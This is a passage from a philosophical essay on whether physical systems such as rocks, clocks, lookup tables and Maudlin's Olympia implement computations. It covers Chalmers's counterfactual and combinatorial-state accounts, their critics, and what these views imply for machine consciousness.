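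The obvious objection is that this gives up a claim both sides accepted at the outset, that consciousness doesn't depend on how anyone classifies a system. Tomasik could reply that the processes in the burnt man's brain occur whatever we call them, and that understanding them doesn't make pain hurt any less. But most people think there is a definite answer to whether the man hurts, and that he would be right about it even if everyone else used the word differently.

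How simple a key is also depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a single word for "the state this rock is in when the man touches the stove", the rock's key could be very short. Anyone who judges keys by simplicity has to rule such languages out, and it would be circular to do so on the grounds that rocks don't have minds.

The weights are also difficult to choose. Suppose that each extra bit in a key halves the weight, a rule Tomasik need not adopt. Each ten-bit key to the five marks then gets 1/1,024, and the 64 keys that yield runs of the two-bit machine get a combined weight of 1/16. That total halves with every further step, so the rock's share in a long mental life is negligible. But if the encrypted man's decoder is the ordinary one plus a secret 128-bit key, the same rule reduces his weight by a factor of about 3 followed by 38 zeros, although his simulated brain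 works as it did before. A gentler rule, such as dividing 1 by the length of the key, would avoid most of that loss. But it would also give the 64 keys a combined weight of 6.4, and the total would grow with every step, because the number of runs doubles each time while the key gets only two bits longer.

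## The requirement that a system respond correctly to other inputs

Many functionalists add the condition that a system must also be disposed to make the right transitions on occasions that never arose. This was already a common reply to Putnam when Chalmers examined it in detail in 1996. Putnam's pairing has to match the automaton only from 12:00 to 12:07. Under the added condition, if the system were in a state paired with the automaton's state m, however it got there, it would go on to a state paired with m's successor. Such a statement about what would have happened is called a counterfactual.

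### Conditionals about what did not happen

One way Putnam's rock fails this requirement is that even the changes it went through were unreliable. A wall whose conditions over five successive seconds are labelled p0 to p4 did go from p1 to p2, but if a lorry had driven past, it might have entered a quite different condition that has no label or the wrong one. Putnam's construction does not rule this out.

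The rock's other failure concerns the transitions that the run didn't use. The two-bit machine used three of its eight on the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1. To implement the machine, a system would also have to satisfy the remaining five:

- in 00 with input 0, it would stay in 00;
- in 01 with input 1, it would go to 11;
- in 10 with input 0, it would go to 01;
- in 11 with input 0, it would stay in 11;
- in 11 with input 1, it would go to 10.

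The labels on the five printed marks establish none of these conditionals. If the margin beside the first mark had stood for 0 instead of 1, the next mark would still have been 7, which the key pairs with 01, but the automaton would have stayed in state 00. The two conditionals about state 11 are true only because z, the mark paired with that state, never appears on the page. So Putnam has reproduced one run of the automaton but not its whole rule.

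Putnam considered the objection that the rock might have entered state b even if it had not been in state a. He replied that such counterfactual claims depend on how similar possible worlds are to each other, which is vaguer than the thing we wanted to explain. Chalmers answers that his own condition requires a lawful connection, not a comparison of worlds. The system must go to b in all, or perhaps most, situations where it is in a. A connection that held only from 12:00 to 12:07 today wouldn't be lawful. The "perhaps most" leaves some vagueness. A laptop under water stops following its program too, and Chalmers doesn't decide whether the definition should include an exception for extraordinary circumstances.

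### How much the requirement excludes

The number of possible transition tables shows how strict this requirement is. A machine with four states and two inputs has eight transitions, each of which could lead to any of the four states, so there are 65,536 possible tables, ignoring outputs. Under the simple mapping account, an observer can match five distinct marks to a run of a machine with any of these tables.

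If a device has exactly four physical states and actually changes as the two-bit machine does, its eight transitions are fixed. If the inputs keep their names, an observer can only rename the states, which can be done in 24 ways. Flipping both bits everywhere gives back the same table, so the 24 renamings yield only 12 different tables. The counterfactual requirement therefore reduces the number of candidates from 65,536 to 12.

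The fraction shrinks quickly as machines grow. With n states and k inputs, there are n^(nk) possible tables, and renaming the states of any one table produces at most n! of them. For ten states and two inputs, the fraction is at most 3.6 million out of 10²⁰, or about one in 28 trillion.

The 12 automata are the same machine under different names, which answers the objection that a system ought to implement only one. Chalmers accepts that a real computer also implements many automata that aren't mere renamings. Every system implements the automaton with a single state, for instance, and one computer can run several programs at once. An observer's choice of which one to talk about doesn't affect which programs the computer is running. Chalmers even accepts that a machine running two suitable AI programs might have two minds.

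However, the count assumes that someone has already defined the device's states. A rock has no predefined set of states, and Putnam's proof relied on the freedom to choose them. Chalmers goes on to prove that even an unremarkable object can satisfy every required conditional if it has enough physical states to group together.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers shows that every system containing both a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, including its counterfactual state transitions. A clock is anything that reliably passes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, such as a wristwatch. A dial is anything with many settings that stays where someone puts it, such as a movable pointer.

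The two-bit machine becomes an automaton of this kind if its input is stuck at 0. State 00 then leads to itself, 11 leads to itself, and 01 and 10 alternate. The construction goes like this:

1. With the dial at 1, pair the clock's first reading with 00, and pair each later reading with whatever the automaton does next, which is 00 every time.
2. Some states are left over, so pick one, say 01. Pair it with the clock's first reading when the dial is at 2, and continue from there with 10, 01, 10.
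3. Only 11 remains. Give it the dial's third setting.

| Clock reading | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 | Dial at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 01 | 11 |
| 2 | 00 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 00 | 01 | 11 |
| 4 | 00 | 10 | 11 |

State 01 is now the physical condition "dial at 2, clock on an odd reading". If the system were in that condition, the clock's next tick would put it in 10, as the automaton requires. This holds even if the dial stays at 1 all afternoon and the system never leaves 00. Passing lorries don't matter either, because the clock is reliable. The one difficulty is that nothing follows the clock's final reading, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never runs out. He thinks most physical systems probably contain something that can serve as such a clock.

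Putnam's theorem therefore still holds in a slightly weaker form, which applies to a pail of water if there is a watch in it.

Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong tool for describing minds. Such an automaton never branches. It follows a single path into a loop, or at most has several such paths, and a watch with a dial has all the structure that this takes. A person would have acted differently if things had gone differently. A videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he did, he remarks, but it wouldn't be a cognitive system. (Whether responses that nobody ever calls on could affect what a person feels is a further question, which he acknowledges and leaves for another occasion.)

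Chalmers argues that this requirement does not deny a mind to someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed, because such a person still has inputs if we draw the system's boundary further in. If someone stimulated the visual cortex, the rest of the brain would respond in complicated ways.

### A device that remembers its inputs

The clock and dial cannot implement a machine whose next state depends on its input. In state 00, the two-bit machine must stay there if it receives a 0 and go to 01 if it receives a 1, but a clock moves to the same next reading either way.

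Another simple part, an input memory, restores the result. It enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as does a paper strip on which a pen records the inputs in order. The mapping pairs a blank strip with 00, and every string that could appear on the strip with the state the two-bit machine would be in after those inputs. The string 1 goes with 01, the string 10 with 10, the string 101 with 00, and the string 1001, from a run that never took place, with 11.

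All eight conditionals now hold. Suppose the strip carries any string paired with 01. If a 1 arrives, the pen adds it, and the key pairs the new string with 11 because we made the key that way. The method always works because no two histories lead to the same string, so no string has to be paired with two states. If the automaton has states that it can't reach from its starting point, a dial handles them as before.

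The strip does not produce outputs, so the system must also have the right boundary behaviour. Chalmers therefore proves only that any system with an input memory, a dial and the boundary behaviour of an automaton implements that automaton, which is weaker than Putnam's claim about rocks. It follows that a gadget that outputs 0 whatever it receives would be testing numbers for primality if somebody fitted it with a recorder and a dial. Chalmers calls this quite counterintuitive but says that we seem to be stuck with it. His result also implies that two people who would behave alike in all circumstances implement all the same automata of this type if each carries a dial and a video camera that records the inputs.

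Chalmers mentions another argument for the same conclusion that doesn't involve cameras. A standard theorem shows that any two finite automata with the same input-output behaviour both implement a simpler automaton with that behaviour. Suppose that whenever a system implements both a complicated automaton and a simpler one inside it, and either is enough to produce the system's behaviour, the system's mind comes from the simpler one. Then any two systems that behave alike have the same mind. A functionalist who rejects this conclusion has to reject that principle or stop describing minds as automata with undivided states.

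A responsive lookup table has to keep track of the inputs so far to find the right entry, so it already has an input memory. It also gives the right outputs. On this account, it therefore implements the same automaton as the machine it imitates, and if implementing that automaton is enough for a mind, the table has one.

Real lookup tables may fail this requirement because they are finite. The table with 31 entries can make correct transitions for four inputs, but it has no entry for a fifth. Chalmers isn't sure whether that disqualifies it, and he asks whether a human being with a finite lifetime is any better off. He is also uncomfortable with the idea that an infinite table would be as conscious as we are.

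### States made of parts

According to Chalmers, the problem is that each state in these automata is a single undivided thing, while the state of a brain or a computer has many parts that affect one another. He therefore introduces the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of elements, called a vector. Each element can take a finite number of values and has its own rule, which determines its next value from the current values of the elements and the inputs.

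The two-bit machine in its original form is a small example. Its vector is [x, y], with one rule for the new x and another for the new y. This version can't compute anything that the four-state version can't, but a physical system must meet different requirements to implement it. Chalmers requires a separate physical region for each element, and the element's values must depend only on what happens in that region.

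Without this condition, someone with the paper strip could still define "x is 1" as "the strip carries a string paired with 10 or 11" and define y similarly, so that one strip would count as both bits. The condition rules this out because the strip has no separate part for y.

Suppose the device has two strips, each recording every input, and the observer reads x from the left strip and y from the right. This gives the right answers on any undisturbed run. But the parts of a real two-bit machine can vary independently, so we also have to consider cases where the strips differ. Suppose the left strip carries the string 1, which gives x the value 0, and the right strip carries the string 0, which gives y the value 0. The device is now in state 00, and if a 0 arrives, it should stay there. Instead, the left strip becomes 10, and x changes to 1. The rule for x is to copy y, but here x depends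 only on the left strip's history.

To get round this, each part would have to record the full contents of every part at every step. Chalmers admits that a device built like this would meet his definition for any combinatorial-state automaton with the same boundary behaviour. With three parts, each record would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer after a hundred steps. For an automaton as complex as a brain, the device would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life. He still thinks the definition should exclude such a device. One of his suggestions is to require a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition instead of many different ones, but he leaves the details to others.

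In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) estimates the chance that an ordinary object satisfies such an automaton by accident. He takes a vector of 1,000 elements with ten possible values each. The vector has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so there are at least that many conditionals to satisfy, and each requires one particular outcome out of at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of states satisfies them all below one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. For the two-bit machine, the same calculation gives one in 4⁸, or 65,536.

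That figure overstates the difficulty for many machines, because each element depends on only a few neighbours. If each of the 1,000 elements depended on three others, a million local conditionals would be enough. With ten possible outcomes for each, the chance would be one in 10 to the power of a million, which is still negligible.

But the number of conditionals can't be what excludes the rock. An undivided automaton with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states and no inputs also has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conditionals, and a big enough clock and dial would satisfy them all, because the observer chooses the groups of states afterwards to fit. The estimate assumes that nobody has chosen the states this way. In the 1993 paper that contains the estimate, Chalmers attributes the rock's exclusion entirely to the requirement that transitions be reliable, whereas in his 1996 paper he attributes it to the requirement that parts be able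 to vary independently. The 1996 argument is better, because a clock and dial can also meet the reliability requirement.

### Sprevak's objections

In *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, Sprevak (2012) agrees that the demand for independent parts is an important insight. But he argues that the account built on it is too narrow, does not explain the idea of a mapping, and fails to stop the triviality arguments.

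Chalmers claims that we can redescribe any other kind of computation as a combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a vector of elements. For a Turing machine, some elements stand for the squares of the tape and others for the read/write head. Sprevak replies that this may preserve what the machine computes while losing how it does so. Engineers distinguish the data on the tape from the control in the head and expect different kinds of hardware for them, but the vector represents both simply as elements. A Turing machine also has to move past every square in between to get from the first square to the 15,000th, whereas an element of the vector can depend directly on any other. One could add a special marking for each such feature, but other architectures would need different and sometimes incompatible markings. Miłkowski (2011) likewise finds the format too narrow for explanation in the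 behavioural sciences, and Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, objects that it doesn't represent algorithms clearly and allows any computation to finish in one step.

This matters a good deal for explaining how people see or remember, but less for deciding whether the pail has a mind. To deny that the pail has a mind, a functionalist can use a description that leaves out some engineering distinctions, as long as it includes whatever organisation minds depend on and the pail doesn't fit the description.

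Sprevak's second challenge concerns what a mapping is. If a mapping between physical and abstract states depended on minds, implementation would too, and if it requires abstract objects to exist, the account takes on a controversial commitment. He accepts that the worry is general, since measurement also pairs physical things with mathematical ones. He still thinks it has force, because Chalmers keeps meaning out of his own definition for being poorly understood. However, nobody concludes that a stone's mass depends on us because we use numbers to weigh it, and a critic would need a reason to treat computation differently.

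The triviality objection is the most serious. Sprevak first shows how easily a vector can become a single label, by using its values as exponents of prime numbers. For the two-bit machine, the label 2ˣ3ʸ turns 00, 01, 10 and 11 into 1, 3, 2 and 6. The states and transitions stay the same, so if a rock can implement the version with numbers, only the demand for independent parts keeps it from implementing the version with vectors. Whether that demand rules out the rock depends on what "independent" means, and he argues that separate regions are neither necessary nor sufficient for independence.

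Separate physical regions for each element aren't necessary, because real machines can do without them. Signals at different radio frequencies can carry different elements through the same place. Some early computers stored bits as pulses travelling one behind another through a single tube of mercury. In a modern computer, a variable can move around the memory while the program runs, as Chalmers himself had pointed out. He was willing to accept a looser condition, but he didn't have one to offer.

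Sprevak picks neighbouring regions inside an ordinary object, such as two touching bricks, to show that separate regions aren't sufficient. By Putnam's argument, an observer can label each brick's states so that they follow any automaton, and can label conditions at the border as the signals between the bricks. Under these labels, the bricks together go through the right sequence of vectors. Sprevak adds that it is "not hard" to make the transitions hold counterfactually as well, but doesn't give the construction.

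This requirement looks hard to meet. In the two-bit machine, changing x from 0 to 1 must change the next value of y. A right-hand brick that runs through its own states like a clock would not respond to the change. If it instead registers the left brick's condition at every step and keeps a full record for the observer to sort later, the bricks become the device that would have to grow larger than the universe. Chalmers's 1996 size argument therefore answers this objection for any physically realistic object, though he conceded that it doesn't rule out such devices in principle.

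Brown also suggests that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs have trivial implementations, much like the ones such automata were meant to rule out. Whether a compact imitation is possible depends on when someone may disturb the parts. Suppose that only the starting values of x and y can vary. Each strip can then begin with its own bit, copy the other's bit at the first step, and append each new input from then on. The observer works out x from the left strip and y from the right. This gives the correct vector for every starting state and every sequence of inputs, and each strip grows by only one mark per step after the first. The imitation fails only if someone replaces one strip mid-run with a strip from a different run.

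## Whether unused responses can matter to experience

While the man was burning his hand, his phone didn't ring. If it had, he would have sworn and left it ringing. Under the counterfactual requirement, his brain counts as running a particular program partly because facts like this are true of it. If running that program is what makes him hurt, his pain depends partly on how he would have responded if the phone had rung.

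In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) list fourteen challenges to consciousness in digital systems. One, which they state following the philosopher Colin Klein, is that whether a system is computing depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. Anaesthetics seem to fit the claim about consciousness, since they presumably work by stopping neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. But the evidence is weak, because a drug that stops a neuron from firing also changes how it would respond to other inputs, and the drug's effect doesn't show which of the two changes removes the experience.

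If only actual events matter to experience, a recording that repeats the events of a conscious run should be as conscious as the run. The counterfactual requirement might still explain why a videotape isn't a computer, but it would give no reason to deny that the tape has experiences.

### Deleting what a robot never uses

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, tries to show that unused responses make no difference by removing them one at a time. He starts from the fact that a branching machine follows a single line once someone has fixed its inputs. With the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, for example, the two-bit machine can only go through 00, 01, 10, 00, 01. Bishop then imagines a robot whose program, for the sake of argument, gives it experiences:

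1. The robot R1 has a red square in front of its camera throughout. It sees bright red and keeps reporting the colour. Its program would also respond correctly to any other scene.
2. A second robot, R2, passes through the same computational states over the same period, but gets them from an open physical system under Putnam's pairing. It has no responses to other scenes.
3. Find a point where R1's program branches on its input, and delete a sequence of states that R1 doesn't enter while the square is red.
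4. Repeat this until no branches are left. Through a series of intermediate robots, R1 has turned into a machine that follows a single line of states, as R2 does.
5. If R1 has experiences and R2 has none, the bright red must disappear or fade somewhere in the series. But each robot differs from the one before only in lacking a sequence that neither of them enters.
6. It is implausible that a piece of program that never runs could affect what the robot feels. So R2 has the same experience as R1.

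Whether a deletion leaves the run physically unchanged depends on how it is made. Erasing the stored instructions for green squares doesn't change what the processor does, because it never reads that part of memory on this run. But Bishop specifies in a footnote that each deletion replaces the branch itself with an unconditional step. The processor then no longer checks the camera's data at that point, so the deletion removes something the robot did on this run as well as something it would have done with different input.

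In other machines, an unused transition may have no separate part that could be deleted. The two-bit machine's run never uses the transition from 00 with input 0. That transition depends on the XOR gate outputting 0 for two 0s, which the gate did at the second step, when the machine was in 01 and received a 0. To remove the unused transition but keep the used one, an engineer would have to add a part that distinguished 00 from 01. The machine's parts have six possible responses, two for copying y into x and four for the gate. The run uses five of these, although it uses only three of the eight transitions.

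The deletions also end with a robot rather than a rock. A robot with a single-line program still stores each state in its own memory, where it can be found without a key. Bishop relies on Putnam's pairing again to get from this robot to R2. Someone could accept every deletion and still reject that last step, on the grounds that the pairing groups the rock's states arbitrarily.

### The clockwork toy

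Bishop adapted his series from Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument, in which someone replaces a brain's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. It is hard to believe that the person's experience would fade while they went on noticing and reporting everything as before. Chalmers objected that Bishop's version isn't parallel, because the chips preserve the brain's sensitivity to its input, whereas R2 "merely acts like a clockwork toy". On this view, each deletion changes how the robot is physically organised, even if the change doesn't show during the run.

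The objection weakens one support for the argument, the robot's report of bright red throughout the series. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the right reading in a 20-degree room, but its reading is no evidence of the temperature. By the end of the series, the robot would report red whatever it saw or felt, so its report is no evidence that the experience has survived.

Bishop replies with a case in which R1's frame store, the memory that holds the camera's image, breaks and always contains a red square. R1 is now as insensitive to the scene as R2, and would report red in front of a green wall. But its program hasn't changed and it reads the same data as before, so its experience shouldn't change either. At most, it is having something like a red hallucination.

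This shows that a system can be conscious without being sensitive to the world outside, as Chalmers already accepts for someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed. But the fault is upstream of R1's program. If someone wrote a green square into the frame store, the program would still respond to it. The deletions remove that response, so the broken frame store doesn't show that the deletions are harmless.

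### Dancing with Pixies

Bishop concludes that if any computer has experiences because of the program it runs, then so does every open physical system, for at least as long as the run lasts. He named the wider argument "Dancing with Pixies". In Bishop and Nasuto's restatement, if computational structure alone determines consciousness, and any physical system can implement any computation for a limited time under a suitable interpretation, then rocks, clouds, rivers and the economy are conscious. They regard this as an absurd form of panpsychism, and say that a theory that can't distinguish conscious things from rocks has failed to explain consciousness.

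A functionalist who accepts the counterfactual requirement will reject the second premise, so the reductio needs the deletion argument or an equivalent.

### Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, had already described a machine that keeps all its unused responses, although the parts that would carry them out never move. He argues that three claims cannot all be true:

- Sufficiency: for any conscious state, there is a program and an input such that any machine running that program on that input is in that conscious state.
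- Necessity: a system can be in that state only if it is performing a nontrivial computation.
- Supervenience: what a system experiences during a period depends entirely on its physical activity during that period.

He finds it just as hard to understand how neurons produce a toothache as how water pipes might, so his argument doesn't rely on the idea that machines made of odd materials can't feel anything. He also rules out tricks like Putnam's, so a rock that sits on a table from 12:00 to 12:02 doesn't count as passing through two states.

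The construction begins with Klara, a clockwork computer that may have to be as large as the solar system. It is a Turing machine whose tape is a row of water troughs, each of which stores one bit by being full or empty. Maudlin picks one run of the program that supposedly produces an experience, and rearranges the troughs so that Klara visits them from left to right. Where Klara would return to a trough, he puts a second trough further along and joins the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same bit.

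He then replaces Klara with an armature that travels along the row, filling and emptying the same troughs as she would. Rods and barriers set up in advance determine what it does at each trough. It would do the same whatever the troughs contained, so at this stage the machine only repeats a fixed sequence of actions.

Maudlin's complete machine, Olympia, restores the missing responses with a float in each trough, latched at the level the water should have when the armature arrives. The armature releases the latch as it passes. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays where it is. A chain connects each float to a complete copy of Klara, held by a block of wood in the state she would be in at that step. If a trough has the wrong contents, its float moves and pulls out the block, the copy takes over, and another chain stops the armature. One extra copy is ready to carry on when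 the armature reaches the end.

A small Olympia for the two-bit machine would have four input troughs. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the troughs are full, empty, full and full. A player displays the states 00, 01, 10, 00, 01 in order. Five copies of the real machine stand behind it, each jammed in one of those five states. If the third trough is empty, its float drops and releases the copy jammed in 10, which goes on to 01 and then 11, as the real machine would. If all the troughs are as expected, none of the copies moves.

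Olympia behaves correctly for every possible input, so Maudlin says that it is running the program and, by the sufficiency premise, is conscious. Without the copies, the armature performs at best a trivial computation that gives the same result for any input, so by the necessity premise it isn't conscious. But on the chosen run, the armature travels along the row in both cases, and the copies, if present, stand still. Because the activity is the same, the supervenience premise implies that either both machines are conscious or neither is.

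### The premise that carries the argument

In Maudlin's view, a computationalist can't give up sufficiency, and giving up necessity would leave computation with nothing to explain. So the argument depends mainly on supervenience. He defends it by arguing that a pain exists entirely while someone is feeling it, so whatever produces the pain should be active then. An object that has no causal contact with the system during that time shouldn't be able to add or remove the pain.

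Maudlin's version of supervenience is stronger than the ordinary physicalist claim that two physically identical systems have the same experiences. Olympia with her copies differs physically from Olympia without them, because the copies add an enormous amount of clockwork. A functionalist can therefore reject his premise and remain a physicalist, but must then accept that unhooking a few slack chains, perhaps millions of miles from the armature, would end the experience without changing anything that moves. Campero and colleagues cite Fekete and Edelman, who ask anyone who thinks experience depends on unused potential to explain how.

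Another response is that the physical activity does differ, because what would have happened differs. Maudlin thinks this would make the word "activity" meaningless, since even someone who believes in immaterial souls could then claim that every difference in the soul is a difference in physical activity. He gives the example of a pinball machine in which a ball released from the same place at the same speed always takes the same path. Moving a pin that the ball never touches changes where other balls would go but doesn't change what this ball does.

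### Replies that look only at the working parts

Several critics accept that idle machinery can't matter to experience, and conclude that it can't matter to whether Olympia is computing. Barnes (1991) argues in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* that a system computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does. The real two-bit machine goes from 01 to 10 because it received a 0, whereas the player in the small Olympia shows 10 because 10 comes next on its list. On this account Olympia isn't running the program on the chosen run, so even if running the program is sufficient for consciousness, it doesn't follow that she is conscious. Hardcastle similarly accuses Maudlin in *Conscious Computations* of misunderstanding the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations.

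Klein has defended a related reply based on dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, as a wine glass tends to break when dropped. Suppose someone attaches a bomb to a steel block and sets it to explode if the block falls. The block would now break if dropped, but it isn't fragile, because the bomb would break it. Olympia's armature is like the block, because if the water were different, the copies of Klara, not the armature, would make the right things happen.

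If only the dispositions of the working parts matter, a machine can run a program correctly for some inputs and not for others. On this view, erasing the robot's instructions for green squares narrows the range of scenes it can handle without affecting what it does with red ones. Bishop is right that this sort of deletion makes no difference. Removing the test of the camera's data can make a difference, because it changes what a working part is disposed to do. A functionalist can say that the experience fades or becomes indeterminate as these changes add up, though it is hard to say how many it takes.

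Kanai and Ma include a similar rule among their conditions for when a division of a system into states belongs to the system itself. A response to an untried input counts only if the part that would carry it out also helps produce the system's present state. In the two-bit machine, y meets this condition because the machine reads it and writes to it at every step. In Maudlin's construction of Olympia, all the activity occurs in the armature and the copies of Klara are idle, although Kanai and Ma identify the armature as the idle part. Their rule still gives the answer they want, because it excludes the copies and the remaining armature computes nothing of interest.

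It also has the odd consequence that Olympia would feel nothing as long as everything went as planned. If an unexpected input released one of the copies, a real Klara would start running, and the program's experience could begin at that moment.

The rule handles the reverse case well. Suppose an engineer attaches a device to the two-bit machine that would force it back onto the recorded run if it ever departed. If the third input were changed to 0, the machine would now end in 00 instead of 01. A simple counterfactual requirement implies that the machine has stopped implementing its automaton, even on a run where the device never acts. If a similar device could take away a man's pain without ever acting, that would be as strange as Olympia's chains. The rule ignores the idle device, but to get this result Kanai and Ma would have to test the machine's parts with the device disconnected, because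 otherwise the device would undo any change they made to y.

What counts as a working part, however, depends on how finely we divide the machine. Suppose the XOR gate has four internal paths, one for each pair of input values, and the path for x = 1 and u = 0 carries no current on the run with inputs 1, 0, 1, 1. If we treat the whole gate as one part, it is active at every step and all four of its responses count, but if we treat each path as a separate part, the unused path is idle in the same way as a jammed copy of Klara.

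### Recordings

A film of a brain shows neurons firing but doesn't reproduce the way one neuron's firing helps cause another's. The projector produces every patch of light on the screen, so the patch that shows the first neuron doesn't cause the patch that shows the second. Likewise, the player that displays the two-bit machine's outputs reads them all from its list, so one output doesn't cause the next. Someone who thinks that experience depends only on actual events can therefore still deny that a recording is conscious, if they count the causal relations between those events as part of what happened.

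This brings back a counterfactual, since "x became 1 because y was 1" ordinarily implies that x would have been 0 if y had been 0. But that counterfactual concerns a part that was working at the time, and it needs no backup machinery.

A harder case is a recording played through the original parts. Suppose an engineer disconnects x and y from each other and drives both wires from a stored list, so that they go through the same voltages in the same order as on the original run. Anyone who thinks the sequence of voltages is enough for experience has to treat the two runs alike. The replay fails Kanai and Ma's standard, because changing y at one step would not affect x at the next. If experience depends on how each state causes the next, a brain whose neurons were all triggered by electrodes would lack something experience requires, even if every neuron fired at the right moment.

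### Neurons that stay silent

Kanai and Ma say that a component which is idle during the actual run is not part of the system's present intrinsic structure. Read strictly, this might exclude much of the brain, since many of the man's neurons stay silent while he burns his hand, including some that would have fired if he had touched ice. By contrast, integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's causal structure, counts inactive elements too, as Campero and colleagues point out.

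Kanai and Ma can answer that being silent is different from being idle. On the run with inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the value of y is 0 before three of the four steps, and each time the machine copies that 0 into x. Campero and colleagues make a similar point about artificial neural networks, where a value of 0 and a unit that doesn't fire both carry information. A silent neuron in the brain may be receiving signals too weak to make it fire, and its silence may allow a neuron it would otherwise have inhibited to fire.

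But if a neuron can contribute by not inhibiting another, the jammed copies of Klara seem to contribute too. The armature keeps moving only because none of them has started up and stopped it. To exclude the copies, Kanai and Ma could require that signals reach a part and affect its condition during the run. This rule would include a neuron that receives weak signals but exclude motionless clockwork. It would also include the floats, since the water acts on them when the armature releases their latches, even though they contain none of Klara's program. It would still exclude any neuron that neither received nor sent signals throughout the experience.

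It is difficult to see how an experiment could test whether inactive neurons contribute to experience. Suppose a surgeon disables a group of neurons that would have stayed silent while a man's hand was burning, and their loss doesn't change the activity of the rest. If inactive neurons contribute to experience, his pain might be different. But the neurons that produce his description of the pain would fire exactly as they would have without the operation, so he would describe the same pain either way.

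## Tables that really answer, and what happens inside them

If a surgeon disabled a patient's silent neurons, the patient would describe the pain the same way whether or not the operation had changed it. A responsive lookup table raises a similar problem on a much larger scale, because it could describe a person's pain perfectly without having anything like a brain.

Such a table needs no key and has the right reply to any input within its range. On Chalmers's account of automata with undivided states, it implements the same automaton as the machine it imitates. So if the table has no mind, arbitrary labelling isn't the reason.

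### Block's conversation machine

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, designed his machine as a counterexample to a definition of intelligence, which he used to mean the possession of thought or reason. The definition is a repaired version of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. It counts anything as intelligent that has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, a capacity that someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still has.

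To build the machine, programmers start with every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. They keep the strings that read as a conversation in which the machine replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds all the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one of those and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

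Block also describes a smaller version, a branching tree with one stored reply to each thing the interrogator might type. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the replies need timing data as well. Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice if both answers came at the same speed. He also observes that the table can be indexed by the interrogator's remarks alone, since each point has one fixed reply and the remarks therefore determine everything the machine has said. The two-bit machine's 31-entry table works the same way.

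Block concludes that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and looks brilliant until we find out that he is copying each one's moves against the other. He infers that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

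He doesn't require every mind to work like ours. Martians who behaved as we do would still be intelligent even if their psychology differed from ours in many engineering details. His machine falls short because it lacks a certain richness of processing, which may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He admits that he can't say much more about this richness.

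The argument concerns thought and reason. Extending it to experience would take a further step, since a newborn can presumably feel pain without being able to hold a conversation. Block's intuitions also rule out more machines than many functionalists would like. He thinks a computer would not be intelligent if it predicted a person's typing by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body, because it would be doing physics rather than thinking about whatever the person was thinking about. Yet that machine does an enormous amount of computation. Anyone who thinks a detailed simulation of a brain could have a mind, while a table could not, needs a reason that applies only to the table.

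### The size of the table

A conversation of 1,000 keystrokes, each one of 26 letters or a space, could be any of 27¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, or about 10¹⁴³¹. Most are gibberish, but the interrogator can type gibberish, and the machine needs a reply to it. If half the keystrokes are the interrogator's, a table indexed by those alone still needs about 10⁷¹⁶ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block considers a similar estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour of meaningful sentences.

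He replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. The definition he attacks is a claim about what intelligence is, so it has to hold for anything that could have the relevant capacity, and a single possible exception refutes it. Similarly, a definition of life that covered paper clips would be wrong even if nobody had ever made a paper clip. He answers the complaint that the table works only for conversations of limited length by pointing out that human conversations are limited too, because people die.

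The same goes for a functionalist who thinks that a man's pain consists in having the right outputs for every input. On that view, anything with those outputs would be in pain, whether or not the universe has enough matter to build it. Small tables do exist, though. The one for the two-bit machine would fit on an index card, and it lacks the machine's inner parts.

A table's size does affect what we can infer from behaviour. A table that could talk for an hour would be too big to exist, so a machine that talks well for that long must produce its replies some other way. McDermott reports that Copeland and Proudfoot defend Turing on these grounds. In their view, Turing claimed only that machines which do well in his test actually think, and a machine too big to exist is not a counterexample.

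### Who did the thinking

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, asks how a giant lookup table that matches a human brain could have been made. Nearly all possible tables produce nonsense, so something has to explain why this one doesn't. He argues that if someone filled it in by running a simulated brain on every possible input, that brain was conscious during the runs, and in some of them it was in extreme pain. The table then passes on what the simulated people said, as a mobile phone passes on what a caller says. If someone instead generated tables at random and picked one that sounded human, the consciousness was in whatever did the picking.

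Block had considered a similar comparison, with a two-way radio. He noted that the person at the other end of a radio hears the question, whereas nothing the interrogator types reaches the people who wrote the table. Any pain that went into writing the table was over before the conversation began. That pain may be a good reason not to make such a table, but we can't infer from it whether there is any further pain when someone uses the table.

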